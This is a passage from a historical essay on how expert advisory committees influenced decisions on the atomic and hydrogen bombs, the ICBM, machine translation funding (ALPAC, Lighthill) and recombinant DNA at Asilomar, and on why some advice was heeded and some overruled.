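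Other historians read the record differently. Malloy thinks Truman probably deceived himself, helped by target reports emphasising military industry, because he was unwilling to delay a weapon that might end the war and strengthen his position against Stalin. According to Burr, Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real decision. We can't tell from the diary whether he was misinformed or preferred not to know, since he might have written the same words in either case.

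The committee recommended a target that included workers' homes. If Stimson repeated that to Truman on 6 June, then Truman had heard that the bomb would hit civilians, which counts against Wellerstein. If Stimson left it out, the committee had failed even to inform the one person who could have stopped the attack. Its advice reached Truman through Stimson, unless Byrnes told him separately, so the members had no way to check what he had heard.

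### Was a warning still possible?

One could still argue that the committee mattered, because it may have been able to change the decision to give no warning, even if it could not have changed the decision to use the bomb. On 29 May Stimson and Marshall had discussed bombing a naval base first and warning the people in any industrial areas they attacked later. Eight days later Stimson brought Truman a recommendation that included neither. Malloy notes that even Robert Newman, a historian who defends the bombings, concedes that the 31 May meeting might have ended differently if Marshall had stayed for the afternoon. The Scientific Panel's letter, from four of the country's best-known physicists, then gave officials a ready answer to the Franck Report.

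The discussion continued after the committee's vote. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, recalled telling Truman on 18 June that the United States should promise to keep the emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb to Japan before using it. He said Byrnes quashed the idea. In another account that Burr cites, McCloy asked "Why not use the bomb?", so he may have remembered his role too favorably. In July Stimson urged Truman to offer clearer surrender terms, including a statement about the emperor, before using the weapon. Truman and Byrnes refused. The Allies' ultimatum of 26 July threatened Japan with destruction but did not mention an atomic bomb.

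Byrnes opposed a warning at each of these points, and he could advise Truman directly. If Stimson had never set up the committee, Truman would very likely have heard the same advice from Byrnes in private, and the military preparations would have continued. So the committee only ratified the use of the bomb. Its effect on the warning is harder to judge. A unanimous recommendation to warn Japan, backed by the secretary of war, might have swayed a president who wanted to think he was sparing civilians. But Byrnes would have had to vote against his own view, and a divided committee would have carried less weight. The actual vote most likely affected Stimson himself, who went into the meeting with doubts and came out with a compromise he could defend.

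### The law the committee was asked to prepare

Postwar legislation was part of the committee's actual task, and its outcome was still open. On 19 July, three days after the first atomic test, four members reviewed a draft law by two War Department lawyers, General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) shows that they disagreed with parts of it. The draft set up a commission of nine, including two army and two navy officers, but Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that Congress would act faster if the commission reflected the military importance of the subject. Conant also disliked the commission's sweeping powers over university research, and Bush thought the rules on secrecy were too broad. The members asked for a new draft that took account of their comments.

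The bill reached Congress in October 1945 as the May–Johnson bill. Many of the project's scientists thought it still gave the armed forces too much power and set harsh penalties for researchers who broke secrecy. They went to Washington to lobby against it and found an ally in Senator Brien McMahon, who led a special Senate committee and introduced a rival bill. After much amendment, his bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

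Congress thus set aside the main work assigned to the committee. The new Atomic Energy Commission had five members, all civilians, as Bush and Conant had wanted in July 1945, but the scientists' campaign and the Senate brought this about. The act also gave the commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists, whose first chairman was Oppenheimer.

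## Two weapons committees with opposite fates: the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and the long-range missile in 1954

Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee had been advising the Atomic Energy Commission for almost three years when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years from the end of the war, but the news shocked politicians and generals. Some of them wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

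In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic explosion heats deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release energy. Deuterium is cheap and adding more makes the explosion bigger, so the bomb's power has no upper limit. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had first recommended research on the bomb and then turned against it, and since early 1947 the General Advisory Committee had supported a slow programme. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's most persistent advocate, recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in all.

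The Soviet test gave Teller powerful allies. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed a hydrogen bomb effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator McMahon, who now chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They inferred this from one Soviet physicist's expertise and from what they took to be Soviet incentives. The commission called its advisers to a special meeting.

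### What the advisers said in October 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make one. The eight who met questioned diplomats, intelligence staff and military leaders. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them the weapon's main value would be psychological.

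Several members changed their minds quickly. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi still thought the country had to explore it, and the physicist Isidor Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway. Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds from the start. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, believed that without Conant the committee might well have supported it.

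By Sunday evening no member would endorse a high-priority programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave technical reasons first. The bomb would probably need tritium, a form of hydrogen that was hard to produce, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. But the committee also wrote that a concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Critics later accused the members of exaggerating the technical problems to support their ethical objections. The physicist Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, answered that the forecast could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew then.

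All eight hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs. They also thought it was far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but the Soviets built one in six years.

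Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, so the pledge could work even without inspectors. Their statement linked American restraint to the pledge only loosely. The link is clearer in the main report, where some members wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviet government responded.

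Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both statements. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviets built it, but did not explain why. None of the eight explained why they now rejected a weapon whose slow development they had supported since early 1947.

### Three months to a seven-minute meeting

The commission normally decided whether to develop a new weapon after consulting the Department of Defense. This time it thought the implications too large and referred the question to Truman, with its own recommendations. Lilienthal (1949), in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, reported that the commissioners had split three to two. He, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass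 destruction. If that failed and the military agreed, they wanted a public decision to develop the bomb. Smyth added that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

The advisers who opposed the bomb went home straight after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while its supporters kept pressing their case. McMahon wrote to Truman that he could see no moral difference between one hydrogen bomb and the 143 atomic bombs that would destroy the same area. The Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it. Karl Compton, who had sat on the Interim Committee, told Truman that it was foolish to renounce the bomb without inspection.

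Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson supported the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so the recommendation depended on Acheson. Acheson discussed it with Oppenheimer, an old friend, and came away baffled. He asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer then gave up his plan to appeal to Truman directly.

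Secrecy made it harder to argue for restraint. After a senator mentioned the bomb on television and the Washington Post picked up the story, Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. Even insiders knew little. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued against the weapon, but according to The New York Review of Books he never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. He therefore could not judge the advisers' claim that the existing stockpile was enough.

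In January the Joint Chiefs sent a longer paper, which Truman said "made a lot of sense". By the end of the month Smyth and Pike were wavering. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, at a cost of $100 million to $200 million, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly. They met Truman for seven minutes, and he agreed. The same day he announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

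The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March, partly because of Fuchs, he secretly approved preparations for mass production, though nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work.

### Had the Soviet bomb already settled it?

Truman overruled the committee, and he may never have considered following its advice. The Soviet test made some American response almost certain, but that response didn't have to be the hydrogen bomb. In the same report, the advisers proposed producing more material for atomic bombs and more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield. In early December three of the five commissioners and many leading physicists still opposed the Super, and Galison and Bernstein write that its prospects "seemed doomed on every front". Yet they call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own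 inclinations, opinion in Congress and his trust in Acheson. By their account he already wanted to build the bomb when he imposed secrecy in November. If so, he had largely made up his mind while the experts were still debating.

An offer to Moscow might have had a better chance than outright renunciation. Fermi and Rabi wanted a pledge, Smyth wanted new negotiations, and even Strauss was prepared to try secret diplomacy first. In a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement, 73 per cent approved of making the bomb, but about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 per cent did. Fewer people supported the outright renunciation that the six advisers in the majority had asked for. Still, Acheson distrusted the Soviets too much to expect anything from an offer, so making one would probably have delayed the programme by a few months at most.

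The government did follow the committee's advice to expand production of bomb material. York notes that a substantial increase eventually came after the report. But on this point the members were mostly endorsing proposals from the commission's own staff.

### York's case for waiting

York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, asked what would have happened if Truman had listened. In his best case, the hydrogen bomb would have come so late that President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, might have agreed to do without it. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, so he also worked out what would have happened if the Soviets had ignored American restraint.

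| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American test in the megaton range | November 1952 | Late 1955 or early 1956 | Late 1955 or early 1956 |
| First Soviet test in the megaton range | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In August 1953 the Soviets tested a smaller bomb, of a few hundred kilotons, that got part of its energy from fusion. York assumed that the United States would have detected the test and then begun a crash programme. The real programme took a little under three years from Truman's announcement to the first big test, and a later one would have had better computers and more experimental results. The Soviets might also have gone more slowly without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a much better design existed and whose fallout may have given them clues to it.

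York argued that even in the worst case, a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because a country needs years to turn a prototype into a stockpile. The United States also had a large atomic arsenal, and in November 1952 it tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, at least roughly as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

One reply is that Soviet work was already under way. York agrees that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. This counts against Oppenheimer's claim, made to Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting, that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans didn't. It doesn't weaken York's calculation, which assumes that the Soviets went ahead.

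The history of how the bomb was designed fits York's argument less well. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early March 1951, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). The earlier concepts had proved inadequate, so if Truman had refused in 1950, he would have given up a bomb that could not have worked. But Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for an experiment that the laboratory had planned in response to the Soviet bomb. York has to assume that without this work someone would have had the same idea soon after 1953. Faster computers would have helped, but they could not guarantee that anyone would have the idea. If the Americans had taken two years longer than York supposed, the Soviets could have had a real lead.

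York also relied on dates that nobody could have known in 1950. Los Alamos had assumed that the Soviets would not have an atomic bomb until 1952, and its associate director, John Manley, admitted that American ignorance of their work was "nearly complete". York says little about what fear might have led the American government to do besides start a crash programme. The National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program* describes the Soviet test of August 1953 as when the Soviets first seemed about to take the lead, even though the Americans had set off a far larger explosion nine months before. A government with no hydrogen bomb would have been more frightened still.

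York is probably right that waiting would not have left the country defenceless, mainly because of its atomic stockpile. His claim that waiting would have done little harm is less convincing.

### Oppenheimer's security hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a government consultant. In December 1953 the government suspended his access to secrets. Strauss chaired the commission by then. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in private in the spring of 1954, and Teller testified against him. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, with Smyth dissenting.

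Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not ruin every adviser who did so. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee, and Conant became the American high commissioner in Germany, although by some accounts his opposition may have kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences. But advisers with anything awkward in their past now knew that officials might use it against them years after they had given unwelcome advice.

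Strauss seems to have welcomed caution among physicists. In 1950 he told the director of the FBI that the Fuchs case would make many of them very careful about what they said in public. Nobody can measure how much advice the hearing suppressed, because the record contains only what advisers were willing to say. Any suppressed advice would mostly have been advice for restraint, since Teller and his allies had risked nothing comparable by calling for more weapons.

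### The committee that asked for a faster missile

While Oppenheimer was losing his clearance, the Air Force was acting on the advice of another committee of scientists. Its chairman, John von Neumann, had helped choose targets in 1945 and had strongly favoured the hydrogen bomb. The committee considered how quickly to build an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that carries a warhead above the atmosphere and releases it to fall on a target about 5,000 miles away.

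The Air Force already had a missile project, Atlas, but had given it little money. Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, puts its funding from 1951 to 1954 at $26 million. Snark and Navaho, two winged missiles that flew more like aircraft, received $226 million and $248 million.

Atomic warheads were too heavy for a rocket of reasonable size and too weak to make up for poor aim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) reports that the 1951 specification called for an 8,000-pound warhead that would land within 1,500 feet of its target. The manufacturer, Convair, thought the missile might have to be 160 feet long. A hydrogen warhead could be lighter, and it would be powerful enough to destroy its target even if it missed by two or three miles.

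The first hydrogen device, tested in November 1952, weighed 82 tons. But in March 1953 von Neumann and Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a warhead weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. According to Gainor's *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), Bernard Schriever, an Air Force colonel who had heard the talk, visited von Neumann in Princeton in May to make sure he had understood it. Less than two weeks later Trevor Gardner, the new special assistant for research to the Secretary of the Air Force, made the same trip.

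In October Gardner set up the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, with eleven members and von Neumann as chair. The members reported on 10 February 1954 that a warhead of 1,500 pounds might be enough, and that the Air Force could have a working missile in six to eight years if it put a new organisation in charge. They had little information about Soviet missiles. Their first draft was more alarming, but in the final version they wrote only that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out".

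Gardner turned the report into a plan to spend $1.5 billion over five years. The Air Force's commanders endorsed the plan in March, partly because they feared losing the missile to the army. On 19 March the Secretary of the Air Force ordered them to proceed. A June order called for building the missile at "the highest speed possible". Schriever took charge of the work, and the first Atlas missile went on alert in September 1959.

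### Would the missile have come anyway?

Few advisory committees have seen such quick results, but Gardner had arranged this one to produce them. Bair writes that he "stacked" it with respected people who already favoured ballistic missiles, and Gardner recalled choosing members who might influence sceptical officers. The Air Staff, the service's headquarters in Washington, had wanted its own Scientific Advisory Board to do the review, but Gardner resisted. He had also already asked his chairman's opinion. Two other members, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, may have been the best people for the job, but they had a stake in the outcome. Gardner hired the company they had just founded to support the committee, and it went on to provide technical direction for the missile programme.

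The physicist Bruno Augenstein also reached the committee's conclusion. His RAND study, published on 8 February, two days before the committee's report, recommended a lighter warhead and looser accuracy requirements. He predicted that with more money and a higher priority the Air Force could have a missile before 1960. Augenstein had finished his work in November without needing the committee's view, but he briefed the committee in December, so the two studies were not fully independent. The Scientific Advisory Board's nuclear panel had backed the prediction of a light warhead in October, though von Neumann chaired both that panel and the committee.

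How much the committee mattered depends partly on what had been holding the missile back. Gainor thinks the main obstacle was technical. Schriever testified in 1956 that a "thermonuclear breakthrough" had made the missile possible, and later estimated that one designed in 1951 would have weighed four times as much as Atlas. The engineer H. Julian Allen had removed another obstacle in 1952, when he found that a blunt nose would keep a warhead from burning up on its way down by pushing most of the heat into the surrounding air. If Gainor is right, any competent review in 1953 would have recommended going ahead.

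The historian Edmund Beard, whom Gainor disputes, argued that lighter atomic weapons had already looked feasible in 1948 and that the Air Staff simply resisted missiles. If Beard is right, the committee did more, because Gardner needed famous scientists to overcome that resistance. Gainor is more convincing about the weapons, since Beard largely ignored how much more powerful a hydrogen warhead was. But Beard is partly right about the resistance, because Gardner would not have chosen persuasive members if nobody had needed persuading.

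The committee probably brought the programme forward by some months and changed how the Air Force ran it. It had less influence on whether the United States would build the missile. Von Neumann had more influence as an individual than the committee did, and he had exercised most of it before the committee met.

York left out the delay that a later hydrogen bomb might have caused in the missile program. If the United States had first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1955 or 1956, von Neumann could hardly have promised a light warhead in 1953, and Atlas might have started years later. The Soviets flew their first intercontinental missile in August 1957, four months before Atlas first flew successfully, but they were slow to exploit this lead. In 1961 American satellites found only about six Soviet intercontinental missiles, so even a two-year delay might have harmed American confidence more than American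 security.

### Why one committee was heeded

The government took the advice to go faster and rejected the advice to hold back, as one might expect after the MAUD Committee's success. It did both in response to a single report from the General Advisory Committee, expanding atomic production as the report recommended and building the hydrogen bomb against its advice. This comparison is more informative than the one with von Neumann's committee, because the same members wrote both pieces of advice over the same weekend.

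The two committees also differed in their political support, not just in the direction of their advice. Von Neumann's committee had a patron in Gardner, who wanted its conclusion and could get it funded. The advisers of 1949 had Lilienthal, who was about to retire and was opposed by the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Secretary and much of Congress. The advisers might have done better under a president who wanted an agreement with Moscow.

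Ignorance of Soviet plans also favoured speed both times. Lawrence and Alvarez said in 1949 that the Soviets might be ahead, and von Neumann's committee said in 1954 that nobody could rule it out. Neither had good evidence, but officials didn't require it because they thought falling behind would be far worse than building an unnecessary weapon. An adviser who recommended restraint had to show that the Soviets were not ahead, or that it wouldn't matter if they were. Even if Truman had refused in January 1950, the advisers who favoured restraint would have had to win the argument again when the Soviets tested their bomb in August 1953. One reason Smyth gave for refusing was that the decision would be easy to reverse, but that also meant it might not have lasted.

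## The ALPAC report and the end of American funding for machine translation, 1966

Sixteen years after Truman overruled his advisers on the hydrogen bomb, the American government followed another committee's advice to show restraint, this time on machine translation, which uses computers to turn text in one language into another. The government had funded this work mainly to read Soviet science.

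On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the words, and the machine printed sentences such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The program had a vocabulary of only 250 items and six rules, according to the historian John Hutchins (2004) in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The Russian stem "ugl-", for example, can mean coal or angle, so the program checked a code attached to the ending that followed to choose the English word. Its designers built it to handle a set of about sixty sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that computers might translate in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

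Ordinary scientific prose was much harder to translate. The programs of the next decade looked words up in large bilingual dictionaries and rearranged them by rule, but they often could not determine which meaning a word had. By the summer of 1964 an Air Force centre in Ohio was machine-translating about 100,000 words of Russian each working day, and people then had to correct the English.

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for nearly all of this. By 1965 Defense had spent $11.9 million, the foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, a total of $19.8 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks that only $12 million to $13 million of this went to American research in machine translation. Much of the rest probably paid for computer equipment.

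### A committee for the three funders

The agencies had formed a joint group to coordinate their spending, and in October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise it. They had begun to worry about the slow progress, according to *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014). The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964.

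ALPAC's six members were Pierce, the psychologist John Carroll, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, David Hays of RAND, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, and a linguist, first Charles Hockett and then Eric Hamp. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. No member was still active in the field, though the committee heard from researchers who were.

The committee first asked whether the country needed more translation, and decided that it did not. *Language and Machines* (1966), published by the National Academy of Sciences, reported that the government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The federal employment office in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. About three-quarters of the physics papers in one survey were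 in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The whole government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved much.

The existing machines saved neither money nor time. The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost about $36 per thousand Russian words and took 109 days on average. The translation service charged $16 per thousand English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. English usually needs more words than Russian, but not enough to explain the difference in price.

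The committee also had results from a reading test in which physics readers given raw machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Correcting the output reduced these gaps to 11 and 13 per cent. In the earth sciences, correction narrowed the comprehension gap only from 25 to 23 per cent. The committee also printed samples from four systems, one of which had translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

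Some of the evidence was weaker than the committee made it look. Seven editors ranked ten translations, and the committee reported that the human ones were better than the Air Force's. But Carroll's own calculation showed that the difference could have been due to chance. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. Hutchins points out that the committee nevertheless quoted at length a translator who hated the task. He also objects to its remark that the 1954 sentences read better than the recent samples, because the designers of the 1954 program had built it for those sentences.

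The committee defined machine translation as producing useful English from foreign text without a human translator or editor. It wrote that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text and that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of anyone doing so. Hutchins, who criticizes the committee on other points, agrees that the quality was poor and did not appear to justify the money. But he faults the members for considering only what American scientists and agencies needed to read. A company that wanted to sell its products abroad, for instance, had different needs.

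### What the committee recommended

The ALPAC report recommended spending in two areas, although people remember it as a recommendation to stop. It wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical translations from it. It also recommended spending on better translation by people, including faster production, ways to measure quality, and computer aids. A West German military agency had impressed the committee by using a computer to print a glossary for each document. Translators who used a glossary made a third fewer errors, and those without one took 66 per cent longer on average.

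For the first recommendation, Pierce asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year to support computational linguistics at four or five centres, more than the agencies had been spending on machine translation in an average year. He did so at the request of Academy colleagues, who feared that officials reading the report by itself might end support for computational linguistics too. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, included Pierce's statement in a covering letter in July 1966, four months before publication.

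Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, writes that the government adopted ALPAC's recommendations, except that it cut spending on long-term computational linguistics instead of raising it. Officials followed only the advice that saved money. Even specialists forgot that the committee had recommended more spending on research. In *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a writer who had gone back to the report for a survey admitted to having forgotten that it contained a positive message, "if I ever knew".

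Most American machine translation projects closed. According to Slocum, the government was funding only three by 1973 and none by late 1975. Wayne State University's project lasted until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, though Texas later found new money. The report also damaged the field's reputation. For years, Hutchins writes, an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". As late as 1984, King introduced a conference panel on whether a second such report was coming.

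### Had the sponsors already lost patience?

Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science* soon after publication, thought the decline had begun well before the committee finished. He wrote that the sponsors had grown more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had reduced their funds. Several projects had already ended by then. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

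The committee's list of grants shows both cuts and increases. The CIA had stopped funding its main project, at Georgetown. The Air Force's spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, but then jumped to $2 million in 1964. The National Science Foundation's grants rose from about $1 million in 1962 to $1.5 million in 1964, and in the spring of 1965 it gave $294,000 to a new project at Chicago. The members found it "ironic" that several agencies were proposing to spend more on machine translation when none was asking for more human translators.

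The outcome was therefore still open, at least at the foundation and in parts of the military. Without the committee, some projects would probably have closed anyway because of disappointing results, while others would have kept their grants into the 1970s. A favourable report would have given officials who wanted to spend more a strong argument. Instead, the committee condemned the whole field at once, which made it hard for any agency to carry on alone. ALPAC steered American research policy, although the sponsors it influenced had already begun to doubt machine translation.

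Some people objected to the decision at the time. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that the committee had never discussed the subject with his team, and predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years. Dostert's 1954 forecast had been about as optimistic, and both were wrong. A better objection came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly read uncorrected machine translations. These were no cheaper than human translations, but they arrived much sooner, and the readers were satisfied with them. The committee's standard may have been too high for readers who knew the subject and only wanted the gist.

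### How long the delay lasted

Hutchins says the ALPAC report also had a great impact in the Soviet Union and Europe, although research continued in Canada, France and Germany. In 1976 a Canadian system called Meteo began translating weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences.

Private firms carried on too. Peter Toma had left the Georgetown project in 1962 and set up a company, whose program probably produced one of the committee's four bad samples. He developed the program into Systran, which the US Air Force installed in 1970 to translate Russian and the European Commission adopted in 1976. The American government largely stopped paying for research but went on using machine translation, because it had no other way to translate so much Russian quickly.

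The American government did not fund machine translation on a significant scale again until around 1990, when the Defense Department's research agency began to fund projects at several universities. At the end of the 1980s, a group at IBM had built a system that used statistics from large collections of text and no rules of grammar. This approach dominated the field after 2000. Today general-purpose AI models translate fluently between many languages in seconds.

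The gap in funding lasted about twenty years, but it probably delayed the technology by less. The projects that closed relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, and Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, considered the cut timely because they had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. Statistical translation needed far more computing power and machine-readable text than anyone had in 1966. The greater loss may have been the money Pierce never got for large-scale work with big dictionaries and collections of text. He wanted that work because he thought small experiments had misled the field before, and some of it might have helped the people who later built statistical systems.

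### Why the funders could end it

Something similar happened in Britain a few years later, with one man instead of a committee. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research (McCarthy, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*), was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for a general view of the field. The council chose an outsider for impartiality, but according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) it was already concerned that British AI research was not delivering what it had promised. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill devoted a chapter to the field's "past disappointments" and was especially critical of attempts to build general-purpose robots as a bridge between automation and the study of the brain. The council published his survey in 1973 with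 replies from critics. It then cut back its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities until the government put new money into computing in the 1980s. Edinburgh, the largest centre, was reorganised but kept going, and Lighthill later claimed that his report had helped it to flourish.

In both countries a handful of public bodies held nearly all the money. Neither ALPAC nor Lighthill had any formal power, but the officials who read their reports could end a project by not renewing its grant. This required no new law or inspectors, and a researcher they turned down had few other places to apply. An advisory committee is strong under these conditions because it has to persuade only a few officials, who already control the funding.

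A technology's only funder may still ignore its expert advisers. The American government was also the only customer for a hydrogen bomb in 1950, but it overrode its advisers' objections because it feared the Soviet Union. By 1966 few officials feared losing a race in machine translation. The three agencies could give it up without losing much, and they could start again later if the committee was wrong.

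The funders also had power only over the work they paid for. ALPAC had little power over a government with its own reasons to translate, such as Canada's, or a firm that supported itself by selling its product, such as Systran. The leading AI companies now similarly rely on private money.

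## Asilomar and the NIH committee on recombinant DNA, 1974–2019

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces from the DNA of different organisms and joining them. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may also use it to make proteins. For example, a bacterium with the human insulin gene can make insulin.

The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to work with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to put them into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a course on Long Island that June, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack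 later called this a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends where it cuts DNA, so any two pieces it cuts will join. When Boyer told a conference in June 1973 what the enzyme could do, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The biologists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

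### Berg's letter

Berg invited six colleagues to a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. Their letter appeared in *Science* that July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method together.

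In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

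The committee had no power to enforce the moratorium, yet scientists everywhere seem to have observed it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found universal compliance even though some biologists disagreed with the committee's reasons and methods. It helped that the people best able to do the experiments had signed the letter. The committee had also kept its list short to make acceptance more likely, and researchers had to wait only until the meeting.

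The biologists at the 1973 conference had asked for a study, and Berg's committee proposed the halt. Several groups were already planning such experiments in the summer of 1974, so the committee did change laboratories' work, at least for seven months.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast, with NIH paying most of the cost. Berg took suggestions but drew up the final guest list himself. About 90 of the roughly 150 participants were American and the rest came from twelve other countries. Almost all the participants were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

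David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They had very little evidence about the risks, since the best way to measure them was to do the experiments they had postponed. Berg, James Watson and the organiser Maxine Singer noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. When one working group proposed detailed rules, a British bacteriologist, Ephraim Anderson, got its members to admit that they had little experience of handling germs that cause epidemics. Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such rules, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

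Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to design bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. The idea was not entirely new, but it was a possible way to resume the blocked research. Some participants worked late that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning.

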